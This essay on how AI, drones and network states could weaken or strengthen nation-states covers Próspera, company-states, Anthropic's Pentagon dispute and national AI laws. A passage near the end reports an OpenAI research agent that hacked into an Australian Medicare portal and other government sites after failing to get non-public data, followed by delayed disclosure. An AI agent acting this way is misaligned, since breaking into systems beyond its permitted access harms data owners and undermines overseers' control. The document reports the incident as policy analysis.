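In *A Shakeup Is Coming for the Nation-State*, published in The New Atlantis, Sims argues that the greater danger to states comes from violence. For most of history, governments could assume that bases and depots deep inside their territory were safe. The Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz thought an attack grew weaker as it moved further into enemy land, as Napoleon's did in Russia. Cheap AI-guided drones can avoid this loss of strength if somebody smuggles them close to the target.

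In a thought experiment, Sims expects weak states to lose control of large areas, where they would exist only in name while companies or warlords provided security. Strong states would survive by watching their people closely, hardening their borders and using AI to stop threats early. He calls the result an AI Leviathan and thinks it could take away much of people's freedom.

His main evidence is two attacks in June 2025. On 1 June Ukraine launched 117 drones from trucks inside Russia and hit air bases as far away as Siberia, more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that it had hit about 20 and destroyed about half of those. On 13 June Israel used drones hidden inside Iran to attack air defences and missile sites just before its aircraft bombed the country.

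Both attacks support the claim that distance protects less than it used to. They are weaker evidence that small groups could do the same, because the attackers were states with excellent intelligence services. Ukraine's operation took about eighteen months to prepare. AI also played a limited part in it. According to Ukraine's security service, pilots flew the drones remotely and AI took over when the signal failed. Neither attack changed who governed any part of Russia or Iran. Iran's police said they had arrested about 21,000 suspects during the twelve-day war, a response more like that of Sims's AI Leviathan than that of his failing states.

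The civil war in Myanmar is a better test of what drones do for rebels. In late 2023 several ethnic armies used modified commercial drones to bomb army posts, and captured many towns in the north. The army then bought large numbers of drones, mainly from China and Russia, and jammed the rebels' drones, while China restricted the rebels' supplies. By the end of 2025 the army had recovered several of the towns. In Sudan, however, the army blamed a rival paramilitary force for drone strikes in May 2025 on Port Sudan, where the government had moved because the city was hundreds of kilometres from the fighting.

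Drones can destroy things in a territory without giving the attacker control of it, because somebody still has to collect taxes and settle disputes there. They can also make it harder for an army to take territory. In Ukraine, they have made it so dangerous for soldiers to cross open ground that Russia gained less than 1% of the country's land in 2025. Drones can therefore help a state protect its borders, even though they also threaten its airfields.

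### Data centres on the front line

If governments come to depend on AI, they will also have to protect the computers it runs on. In March 2026, during the war that began with American and Israeli attacks on Iran, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. Another landed near a third AWS centre in Bahrain. According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, the Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, called this the first confirmed military attack on a very large cloud provider.

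AWS keeps its equipment in several separate zones, so that others can take over if one fails. This works well against fires and power cuts, but less well in a war. The zones in each region are within 100 kilometres of one another, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026), so the same enemy can reach all of them, and their guards and fences are there to stop intruders, not missiles. In April a second Bahraini zone failed, and the whole region went offline. AWS said in September that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of its three Emirati zones, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026). Most customers had moved their systems elsewhere by then. Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain*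 (2026) quotes the company as saying that the damage exceeded what its services "are designed to withstand".

These attacks provide little evidence for or against Sims's argument that distance no longer protects, because the Gulf sites were within about 200 miles of Iran, which has a large stock of missiles and drones. They do show that cloud computing depends on particular buildings that are hard to hide. The Emirates plan a five-gigawatt AI complex. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* gives an estimate of at least $50 billion per gigawatt, so the complex would cost at least $250 billion at full size. Officials have considered building data centres underground and placing drone defences near them. Amazon and Microsoft still intend to open data centres in Saudi Arabia by the end of 2026, so the attacks have not driven the industry out of the region.

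Governments can also keep copies of their data abroad. In 2017 Estonia agreed with Luxembourg to store copies of its most important records there, with legal protection like that of an embassy. Semafor's *Gulf AI infrastructure faces its first stress test* (2026) reported that Saudi Arabia and the Emirates were exploring similar "digital embassies". The Emirates normally have strict rules on where companies keep data, but after the strikes they let some organisations move theirs abroad. Keeping all data at home protects a state from foreign courts and companies, but leaves the data exposed if the territory is attacked. A copy abroad is safe only while the host government keeps its promise to protect it.

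### What decides between strength and weakness

It matters who gets the technology first. Bullock and colleagues fear that states will weaken if private groups adopt AGI faster than governments. Rebels in Myanmar gained from using drones first, but within about two years the army had more of them. Governments usually have more money than rebels and can buy from other governments, so rebels may not keep an early lead in a technology that is for sale. Their lead could last longer if they used it to seize the capital, or if the government could not use the equipment it bought, like the tax department that did not act on its own model's findings.

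A state's control of its territory also depends on whether attack or defence is cheaper. An Iranian-designed Shahed drone costs perhaps $20,000 to $50,000, while a Patriot missile that can shoot it down costs around $4 million. A government can't afford to protect every power station at that price, and an attacker needs to hit only a few. Ukraine has reduced the gap with interceptor drones that cost a few thousand dollars each. If such defences become cheap and reliable, states should regain most of the protection that distance used to give them. If they don't, rich governments could still protect their most important sites, but poor ones might have to leave much of their territory exposed.

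It also matters who controls the AI that a state relies on. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) points out that many governments, especially in poorer countries, have legal authority over digital systems that run on infrastructure they don't control. Small states, which would depend on foreign suppliers for defence, could therefore also come to depend on them for collecting taxes and catching criminals.

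AI could also make the same state stronger in one place and weaker in another. A BBC study in late 2024 found that Myanmar's army fully controlled only about a fifth of the country. But in the towns it holds, the authorities check the names of travellers and hotel guests against a national database to find opponents and people avoiding conscription. The state is a despotic Leviathan in those towns and may be an absent one in the hills. Other governments still treat Myanmar as a single state, as they did Somalia after 1991.

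## Political communities without a territory of their own

Weber's definition ties a state to a place, because a monopoly of force has to apply somewhere. Some technologists think that political communities could instead form online, among people who choose one another, and that AI could run most of their services. Buterin's *Network sovereignties are at least four different concepts in one category* describes projects ranging from a car-free neighbourhood near Phoenix to an autonomous zone in Honduras. He co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum and has supported several such experiments. People often confuse the four cases in the table, which differ in who holds the land and whose law applies there.

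| Case | Land | Whose law applies | Is it a state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonian e-residency | None beyond Estonia's own | Estonia's | No, it is a service of an existing state |
| Tuvalu | Nine low islands and atolls that the sea may cover | Tuvalu's | Yes, and a member of the United Nations since 2000 |
| Próspera | Private land on a Honduran island | Disputed between the zone and Honduras | No |
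| A network state | Scattered plots that members would buy | The host countries', until other states recognise it | None exists yet |

E-residency changes the least. Since 2014, foreigners have been able to apply to Estonia for a digital identity that lets them sign documents and run an Estonian company from abroad. More than 120,000 people have received one. They get no citizenship, no vote and no right to live in Estonia, so they are customers of the Estonian state rather than members of a new community.

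### The legal test, and Tuvalu

Lawyers usually define a state by starting from the Montevideo Convention, which a group of governments in the Americas signed in 1933. It lists four elements: a permanent population, a defined territory, a government, and the capacity to enter into relations with other states. Under the convention, a state exists whether or not others recognise it. In practice, recognition matters a great deal. Somaliland declared independence in 1991 and has its own government, army and currency, but no member of the United Nations recognised it until Israel did so in December 2025.

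A political community can also keep its diplomatic recognition after losing its territory. The Order of Malta, a Catholic order of knights, lost Malta to Napoleon in 1798. It still issues passports and has diplomatic relations with more than a hundred states, though few lawyers count it as a state.

Tuvalu could face this problem on a larger scale, because its land averages about two metres above sea level. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' main court, gave an advisory opinion on states' duties over climate change. It held that an existing state does not automatically stop being a state if it loses one of the elements that make it up.

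Verfassungsblog's *Statehood in the Climate Crisis* (2025) sets out two readings of the Court's sentence on a state that loses one element of statehood. The Court may only have restated the usual rule that a state survives a military occupation or the collapse of its government, as Somalia did. Or it may have meant that a state can survive the loss of all its land, since the sentence comes straight after a passage on rising seas. Two judges criticised the Court for not supporting the second reading more clearly. Another, Peter Tomka, doubted that this reading had any basis in law, arguing that past cases mostly concerned temporary losses and that principles such as self-determination presuppose a territory. The Court also mentioned the loss of only one element, while a submerged country could lose all four, because without land its people would scatter, its government would have little left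 to govern, and it would struggle to conduct foreign relations.

Tuvalu's government is preparing for the state to outlast its territory, although lawyers disagree about whether it could. In 2022 it announced that it would recreate the country online, and it has since made 3D scans of its islands and explored digital passports. In 2023 it amended the constitution to declare that the state will continue permanently even if it loses its territory. Pacific governments declared in the same year that their states would continue despite rising seas. Tuvalu has also built about seven hectares of new, raised land in its capital.

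Tuvalu's most practical measure is a treaty with Australia, in force since 2024. Australia recognises that Tuvalu's statehood will continue, and admits up to 280 Tuvaluans a year as permanent residents. In return, Tuvalu must get Australia's agreement before making security arrangements with any other country. Applicants for the first places in 2025 and their families made up about four-fifths of the population. At 280 a year, more than half of today's 10,000 inhabitants could leave within twenty years.

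Statehood would still be valuable to Tuvaluans abroad. Their government sells fishing licences for more than 700,000 square kilometres of ocean and earns millions of dollars a year from the internet domain .tv. But a government without land would have to work from another country, on whatever terms its host allowed. The opinion would not help an online community become a state, because the Court addressed only established states.

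### The argument for network states

In *The Network State* (2022), Balaji Srinivasan, an investor and former chief technology officer of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, described how an online community could become a state. People with a shared moral aim would first gather online around a founder and learn to act together. Only then would they pool money to buy buildings and land in many countries, link these places through the internet, and adopt a common cryptocurrency. A public digital ledger would show the number of members, their income and their property. Because many United Nations members have small populations, Srinivasan argues that an online community of a few million might persuade an existing government to recognise it.

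Buterin, reviewing the book, noted that Srinivasan admired *The Sovereign Individual* but cared more than Davidson and Rees-Mogg did about morality and community. Srinivasan's political case is similar to theirs, though. He argues that people can leave a country that governs them badly, so governments must compete for them, and that in the long run communities people choose will do better than countries they are born in.

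People move much less than Davidson and Rees-Mogg's forecast required, which is largely why it failed. Gallup found in 2023 that 16% of adults, more than 900 million people, would like to emigrate permanently. Most people want to stay, and most who want to leave can't, largely because other governments won't admit them. A network state could not admit them simply by buying land. Kiribati's government bought about 20 square kilometres in Fiji in 2014, but Fiji still decides who may live there.

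Even where moving is easy, taxes and policies seem to persuade few people to move. The sociologist Cristobal Young and colleagues found in American tax records that about 2.4% of millionaires moved to another state each year, compared with 2.9% of the whole population. Businesses, spouses' careers and children's schools often tie millionaires to a place. If AI did most jobs, work would no longer tie people to a place. But people who lived on payments from their own government could lose their income by emigrating.

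Governments compete for mobile money, as their falling corporate tax rates show, but they also cooperate to limit the competition. More than 130 governments agreed in 2021 on a minimum corporate tax of 15%, though the United States later won an exemption for its own multinationals. The economist Albert Hirschman showed in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that an institution need not improve when people leave it. When Nigerian farmers and traders could send their goods by lorry, the state railway lost the customers most likely to complain, and its service stayed bad because the government covered its losses. An autocrat may likewise welcome the emigration of his critics.

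### The cost of protection

The claim that chosen communities will win also depends on whether they can protect themselves. Estonia planned to spend more than 5% of its GDP on defence in 2026, about €1,700 per inhabitant, and still relies on NATO. A network state with as many members as Estonia has inhabitants would have to defend dozens of separate places, each inside another country. About twenty recognised states have no army, but they depend on allies and on the norm against conquest, and that norm gives little protection to a community that nobody recognises.

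In 1972 Michael Oliver, an American property developer, had sand piled on two Pacific reefs and proclaimed the Republic of Minerva there. Within months the king of Tonga led an expedition that took down its flag. The republic had its own currency but no means of resisting Tonga, which had fewer than 100,000 people.

Private courts are cheaper than private armies, but they also depend on states. Companies often choose private arbitrators to settle their disputes, and more than 170 governments have promised under a 1958 convention to enforce the arbitrators' decisions. If the loser refuses to pay, the winner asks an ordinary court to seize the loser's property. Dubai has gone further with its International Financial Centre, which has had its own commercial law and English-language courts for two decades and has registered thousands of firms. The arrangement lasts because the rulers of the United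 Arab Emirates want it and their officials enforce the judgments.

### Próspera

Honduras shows what can happen when a host government changes its policy. In 2009 the economist Paul Romer proposed that poor countries attract investment by letting new administrations run thinly populated areas under different rules. The Honduran Supreme Court struck down the first law based on this idea in 2012. Congress then removed four of the judges and amended the constitution to allow the zones in a new form, according to *Torna l’offensiva per privatizzare intere porzioni del Paese*, an article by PeaceLink, a campaign group that opposes the zones. The new zones, called ZEDEs from their Spanish initials, could set their own taxes, regulations and civil courts, while Honduras kept control of criminal law, defence and foreign policy.

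Próspera, on the island of Roatán, is the best known of the three that opened. It started with about $120 million, partly from the technology investors Peter Thiel, Marc Andreessen and Sam Altman, according to la diaria's *Próspera*. On its website, Próspera claims more than 500 firms and 1,700 residents from 40 countries, but residents need not live there. The company chooses four of the nine members of the zone's council, so it can veto important decisions, which need six votes.

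President Xiomara Castro, who took office in 2022, had campaigned against the zones. Critics feared that they would spread, and The Intercept (2024) reported a United Nations warning that they could one day control 35% of the country. Congress repealed the law in 2022. The government had granted the zones 50-year concessions, but in September 2024 the Supreme Court declared the zones' legal basis unconstitutional, as Reuters' *Honduras top court declares self-governing ZEDE zones unconstitutional* (2024) reported.

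The investors say Honduras guaranteed the zones' legal framework for 50 years, and they have taken the government to ICSID, the World Bank's centre for disputes between states and foreign investors. They first claimed $10.8 billion, the figure given in IISD's *Honduras Rejoins ICSID, Deepening Exposure to Multi-Billion Dollar Claims* (2026). According to Mealey's *Honduras’ Bid To Bifurcate $1.6B Island City Arbitration Denied By Tribunal* (2026), they now seek about $1.6 billion. That is still around 4% of Honduras's GDP. In ICSID's *Procedural Order No 6* (2026), the tribunal refused to consider Honduras's objections to its jurisdiction before the rest of the case.

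The conflict has got worse since Nasry Asfura became president in 2026, although many people expected it to ease because his National Party had created the zones. Honduras's state attorneys say that on 15 September Jorge Colindres, who heads Próspera's administration, swore in a lawyer as the zone's "civil prosecutor", with powers over public order and the forced collection of taxes. Six days later they filed a criminal complaint accusing both men of treason and usurping public functions. El Heraldo's *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR* (2026) reports that the company replied that it was not a party to the complaint, proposed talks, and promised to attract more than $1 billion if the government let it operate.

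La Prensa's *El futuro de las Zedes sigue pendiente de una solución legal* reports that the zones' firms are still operating, but without the legal conditions that drew them there. *Próspera Under Attack*, in Roger Stone's newsletter Stone Cold Truth, says that local officials have declared 267 of Próspera's businesses illegal. Stone is an ally of Donald Trump and supports Próspera. Próspera warns residents and investors of the risk of violence and expropriation. Its main remaining defence is an international tribunal, whose power over Honduras comes only from treaties that governments signed.

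Other projects have avoided such conflicts by claiming less. Srinivasan opened the Network School in 2024 in a hotel in Malaysia, where Malaysian law applies and foreigners need permission to stay. Buterin organised Zuzalu, a temporary community of about 200 people that spent two months in Montenegro in 2023. According to ForkLog, he said that questions about its governance were unresolved. The company Praxis, which calls itself the first "Digital Nation", announced $525 million of financing in 2024, payable as it met targets. Praxis says in *Singularity Politics* that it will acquire physical territory "eventually". No member of the United Nations has recognised any of these projects as a state.

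### Objections and replies

Buterin likes the idea of experimenting with new communities, but he thinks Srinivasan's plan gives founders too much lasting power and that network states might serve only the rich. Supporters reply that members who dislike a founder can leave, and that some communities could set out to help poorer people. Leaving is a weaker safeguard for a family that has bought a house in the community than for someone who has joined a chat group.

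Another objection is that members can consent to a community's rules, but almost all usable land has neighbours, and some of it has inhabitants, who never joined. Residents of Crawfish Rock, a village next to Próspera, protested in 2020 that nobody had properly consulted them. Indigenous leaders in eastern Honduras made the same complaint in July 2026 about a proposed technology park there, according to Política Argentina's *Ciudad "autónoma" en Honduras* (2026).

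Supporters also point out that many countries began as an idea that few people took seriously. Srinivasan's favourite example is Israel. Theodor Herzl published a book calling for a Jewish state in 1896, Zionists around the world raised money to buy land, and Israel declared independence in 1948. But the Zionists needed the consent of the Ottoman and then the British authorities to settle, and Israel survived only by winning a war in which about 1% of its Jewish population died and around 700,000 Palestinians fled or were expelled. The example supports the claim that a scattered community can become a state, but not the hope that it can do so through land purchases and persuasion alone.

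### What AI agents could add

AI could make running a small community much cheaper by doing the administration. Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* goes further and argues that AI could replace many government rules with private agreements. It builds on the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that people can settle a nuisance between themselves if bargaining costs little. Krier, who also co-wrote the paper on AGI and the narrow corridor, works on policy at Google DeepMind but was writing in a personal capacity.

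Suppose a developer would gain $100,000 from a building that each of 1,000 neighbours dislikes as much as losing $40. He could pay each of them $50, and everyone would be better off. But if each agreement cost $100 in time and legal fees, the negotiations would cost $100,000, his entire gain. If AI agents could reach the same agreements for ten cents each, the negotiations would cost $100.

In Krier's scheme, everyone has an agent that knows their preferences and bargains for them. The agent of a family whose child has asthma would charge a diesel lorry more to use their street, and the lorry's agent would pay or choose another route. Because a neighbour might demand an absurd price, residents could pool their agents, which would combine everyone's private minimum into a single offer. People who claimed a very high value for their property could have to pay tax on that value.

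However, an agent may serve its developer, a platform or advertisers as well as its user, as Stocker and Lehr (2025) warn in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*. A reader commenting on Krier's essay, published by the Cosmos Institute, objects that rich people would have better agents, which could outwit everyone else's. Krier suggests that governments pay for a basic agent for everybody, as some do for defence lawyers. He also accepts that the courts and democratic politics must first decide whether people have a right to quiet or a right to make noise, because that determines who pays whom.

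If bargaining were easier, a few thousand people scattered across fifty countries could share an arbitration service, an insurance scheme and a school, which would cost them too much today. But most of Krier's examples concern fumes, noise and buildings, which affect whoever lives nearby. Two neighbours who belonged to different online communities would still need a common rule about noise at night, and somebody to enforce it on both. His proposal would therefore mainly change how territories are governed.

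It also wouldn't protect anyone from force. Krier insists that the state must still enforce contracts, punish crime and defend people against armies and terrorists. Software can hold a deposit and release it once both sides have kept their promises, but it can't evict a trespasser or stop a police raid. Krier also discusses Acemoglu's point that a ruler can break his own promises because nobody stands above him to enforce them. Krier hopes that public records and automated audits would make this more embarrassing, but Honduras's 50-year concessions were already public, and that did not save them.

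A community could in principle buy armed drones to make up for this weakness. Host governments would probably treat that as a private army, since Honduras has already made an accusation of treason over the appointment of a single prosecutor.

### Overlapping authorities

Territorial states could also lose their supremacy without any new state appearing. In *The Anarchical Society* (1977), the political theorist Hedley Bull described a possible "new medievalism", a modern, secular version of the political order of medieval Europe. No medieval ruler was supreme in his territory, because he shared authority with vassals below him and with the pope or emperor above. Bull imagined a Britain in which London shared so much power with Scotland and Wales, European bodies in Brussels, and world bodies in New York and Geneva that nobody could say which of them was sovereign.

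Bull named five signs of such a change: states combining into regional bodies, existing states starting to break up, private groups again using violence across borders, cross-border organisations growing, and technology unifying the world. In 1977 he did not think these trends had gone far enough to end the system of states.

The first two signs are now stronger in Europe, where the European Union makes law for its members, and Scotland and Flanders have gained parliaments with wide powers. But Bull counted a break-up only if the parts stopped short of becoming sovereign states, and most of the regions that have broken away since 1977 did become sovereign. Organisations that work across borders have multiplied, and the internet has connected most of the world, though China's government controls much of what its people can see online.

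Violence by private groups would be the clearest sign that states were losing their special position, but the evidence is mixed. The Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company, fought in Ukraine, Syria and several African countries, and in June 2023 it marched towards Moscow. Within months its leader was dead and the Russian government had taken over most of its operations.

Bull did not recommend a return to overlapping authorities. He thought a new medieval order might be more violent than the system of states, because medieval Europe had been. Próspera is a small example of the danger, since two administrations now claim the right to tax and police the same streets and have no agreed way to settle the dispute.

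## Whether AI companies could take over the powers of states

Próspera's investors tried to get some of a state's powers by agreement with a poor government. In the past, company-states held far larger powers. These were private companies that could raise armies, run courts and make treaties, and several of them ruled large parts of Asia, Africa and North America between about 1600 and the 1920s. Some writers think the companies that own digital infrastructure, and now the most capable AI, are acquiring comparable power.

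### When companies governed

The English East India Company began in 1600, when Elizabeth I gave a group of London merchants a monopoly on English trade with Asia. Later charters let it build forts, hold courts, and make war and peace with non-Christian rulers. In 1765, eight years after its troops had defeated the ruler of Bengal, the Mughal emperor gave it the right to collect taxes there, and it came to govern perhaps twenty million people. By 1803 its army had about 260,000 men, more than the British army.

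The Hudson's Bay Company received a similar charter in 1670 for all the land whose rivers drain into Hudson Bay, more than a third of present-day Canada. It had few soldiers and depended on trade with Indigenous peoples, who mostly continued to govern themselves. Its courts mattered mainly to the settlers around what is now Winnipeg.

The political scientists Andrew Phillips and Jason Sharman explained the rise and fall of such companies in *Outsourcing Empire* (2020). European rulers wanted trade and territory overseas but lacked the money and officials to get them. A company could raise the money from investors, and its local managers could make decisions without waiting a year or more for an answer from London. But fighting and governing cost more than most companies could earn from trade, especially once they had to fight European rivals. Europeans also came to think that only states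 should wage war and govern.

Both reasons fit the East India Company. In 1772, seven years after it gained the right to collect Bengal's taxes, it was close to bankruptcy and had to ask the British government for a loan. In return, Parliament gradually took control of its policy, and in 1813 ended its monopoly of the India trade. In 1857 many of the company's Indian soldiers rebelled, and the next year the Crown took over its territories and army. The Hudson's Bay Company gave up its land to Canada in 1870 for £300,000 and continued as a retailer, closing its last department stores in 2025. The British South Africa Company, which ruled what are now Zimbabwe and Zambia until the 1920s, never paid its shareholders a dividend while it governed.

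### The technopolar claim

Ian Bremmer, who runs the political risk consultancy Eurasia Group, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2021 that the world was becoming "technopolar", with technology companies holding power alongside states. These companies build and run the digital space in which people work, argue and shop, and they set its rules. That January, Facebook and Twitter had removed a sitting American president from their platforms, though no law required it. Unlike the East India Company, whose power came from a royal charter that Parliament could change, technology companies have no charter that a government could revoke, because they built their networks before governments had decided what the rules should be.

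Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, argues that AI is starting to escape the law altogether. Companies cross borders more easily than the officials who regulate them, and governments that buy surveillance systems are reluctant to reveal how they work. AI agents are not legal persons and do not fear punishment, so Veitch thinks it is a category mistake to call their actions legal or illegal. He believes that states weaken themselves by building such systems into their own departments, and cites Palantir, an American data company that aims to become "the US government's central operating system".

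However, the law has long dealt with things that can't be guilty. If a dog bites somebody or a boiler explodes, a court can hold the owner or the manufacturer responsible. This works for AI as long as somebody identifiable makes or runs it. Veitch's argument is stronger for agents that run on decentralised networks and control their own money, because the victim might find nobody to sue.

### Force, law, tax and loyalty

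The East India Company had most of the powers of a state. Today's technology companies have substitutes for some of them.

| Power | East India Company, about 1800 | Large technology and AI companies, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Force | Its own army and warships | No army, but they supply services that armies rely on |
| Law | Courts in its own territories | Rules for users, which courts can overrule |
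| Tax | Land taxes, collected by force if necessary | Fees, which customers can sometimes avoid |
| Loyalty | Soldiers it had to pay and could not always trust | Staff and customers who can leave |

The best evidence on military force comes from Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX. Ukraine asked for it days after Russia's invasion in February 2022, and its army soon relied on Starlink to direct drones and artillery. That September Musk in effect vetoed a Ukrainian attack on Russian warships by refusing to extend coverage to Crimea, saying he feared the attack could lead to a nuclear war. In 2023 the Pentagon began to pay for Starlink under contract, which made the service depend less on Musk's wishes. In February 2026 SpaceX worked with Ukraine to cut off terminals that Russian troops had been using without permission.

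Starlink can refuse to help an army, but it can't seize territory or defend its own offices by force. It also needs governments' permission to launch satellites and use radio frequencies. Governments can put heavy pressure even on foreign companies. In 2024, after Musk's social network X refused to block accounts as a judge had ordered, Brazil's supreme court blocked X throughout the country and froze Starlink's local bank accounts to cover X's fines. X gave in within six weeks.

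Companies can collect something like a tax if customers have nowhere else to go, as Apple and Google did by taking up to 30% of sales in their app stores. But they still pay taxes to governments, and they are smaller than their market values suggest. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it joined the Nasdaq stock exchange on 19 November 2026, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026) ("The conflict between the Pentagon and the company that develops Claude"). The listing valued it at well over a trillion dollars, about as much as the US federal government collects in three months.

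Companies are weakest at inspiring loyalty. Very many people have died for nations, but few would die for a software supplier. In an August survey cited in The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), 44% of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17% as an opportunity.

AI could make the history of company-states a weaker guide to the future. The East India Company's soldiers rebelled over pay and religion, which armed machines would not do, and AI officials might govern a territory cheaply enough to leave a profit. That would remove one of the two reasons Phillips and Sharman give for the failure of company-states. The other would remain, because states now expect to be the only bodies with armies and could attack a company that raised one.

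### Dependence on foreign clouds and models

A company can weaken a state by withdrawing services the state can't work without. In July 2025 Microsoft cut off Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner part-owned by Russia's Rosneft, from its email and data after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Nayara regained access within days, after going to court. In September 2025 Microsoft withdrew some cloud and AI services from an Israeli military intelligence unit, after reports that the unit was using them to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft made both decisions, though in the Indian case it was responding to the EU sanctions.

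Access to AI models is vulnerable in the same way. An Australian parliamentary inquiry recorded evidence that export controls and suppliers' decisions can restrict access even between close allies, according to the law firm Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026).

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the US government fell out with Anthropic, one of its AI suppliers, over military use of the company's model, Claude. The armed forces already used Claude in classified systems, and the two sides were negotiating a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic wanted to keep its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous lethal weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on using the model for any lawful purpose. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026) reports that on 27 February President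 Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a term the government had historically reserved for foreign adversaries.

The armed forces could not drop the model at once. A month later, The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* quoted a newspaper report that Claude was "deeply embedded" in military systems and that the Pentagon was still using it in the bombing of Iran. Days before the ban, Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply its technology.

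The government relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California permanently blocked the label under one of them. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that she found officials were punishing Anthropic for criticising them, and that the company had no backdoor into models running on national-security systems. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label under the other law by two votes to one. The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the results differ because the law in the California case requires a bad motive, whereas the majority in Washington thought the other law required only a reasonable fear that the product might fail when the department needed it. As evidence,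 the government cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency.

The Washington ruling lets the Pentagon bar Claude from its own work and its contractors' work for it, but not from the rest of the government, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that seventeen former national security officials supported the request, warning that the ruling would let any administration punish companies that fell out of favour. The government opposed the request on 18 November, and the court appears not to have decided it by early December. Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the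 government in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

Anthropic says the exclusion cost it billions in lost business, although the record share sale still went ahead. The company could limit how the most powerful army in the world used its product, but only while the army kept buying it. When the government retaliated, Anthropic went to the government's own courts. The dispute therefore gives little support to the idea that AI companies are displacing the American state. If anything, the former officials feared that the state would have too much power over the companies.

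### Voluntary promises and new laws

Four days after the Washington ruling, Anthropic joined Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes Musk's AI business, in signing an accord with Trump on what he calls "Super Intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* lists its four layers of oversight: controls on the models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent auditor, and a board committee. The government does not appoint the auditor, and there is no common testing method. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves".

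On 3 December, the companies in the accord agreed to hire their auditors by the end of 2026, to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and to aim for a first board review by the same date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They face no penalty for missing these deadlines. But the US government may be letting the companies supervise themselves by choice rather than because it lacks the power to intervene, as it had shown months earlier that it was willing to punish an AI company.

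Britain is better evidence of state weakness, because its AI Security Institute, one of the best-known public bodies that test AI models, depends on developers' voluntary cooperation. A committee of MPs has asked for a law and a separate regulator that could pause risky training or stop a model's release, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

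Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to demand information from makers of general-purpose models, test the models, and order a company to restrict or withdraw one from the European market. The Commission can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It has had these powers for only four months, which is too short a time to judge how firmly it will use them, especially since the American government has threatened trade measures over European digital rules.

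Australia decided to legislate after one of OpenAI's AI agents broke into a government website. In June 2026 the company asked an experimental agent to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one agency, then hacked into a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from documents released to parliament. OpenAI had recorded the break-in internally by 12 August but told the government only on 10 September, in an email to an inbox that staff checked once a day. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days later.

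OpenAI's agents entered at least five Australian government websites, and the company notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving misbehaving agents. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a hearing in Sydney on 6 October, after its chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined to appear. Kwon agreed that Australia might never have found the breach if OpenAI had not reported it, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

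On 10 November the government announced mandatory duties for companies with the most advanced models, including independent evaluation and rapid reporting of incidents, and a new regulator to enforce them. It also accepted all 18 recommendations of an official review. One was for a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to stop their models doing harm (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*). The offence would resemble the law on dangerous dogs and would address much of Veitch's objection.

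By early December the parliamentary inquiry had published its own final report, with 46 recommendations, including that independent evaluators work inside AI companies with access like an employee's. None of the recommendations is law yet, and the government is expected to introduce legislation in 2027. Australia was weak at detecting what the agent had done, but it could still set the terms on which OpenAI operates there.

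### AI sovereignty

Governments increasingly describe their answer as AI sovereignty, meaning a country's control over the AI systems, computing and rules it depends on. *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness* (Belli, 2026) defines it as a country's capacity to understand, develop and regulate AI, and divides the technology into eight layers, from data, models and computing power to energy, education and cybersecurity. Most of the practical choices concern data, computing and rules.

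Governments can require companies to store data within the country, but that doesn't guarantee national control over it. A 2018 American law lets American authorities demand data from American companies wherever they store it. In 2025, a Microsoft executive told French senators under oath that he could not guarantee that French public data would never go to the American authorities without France's consent.

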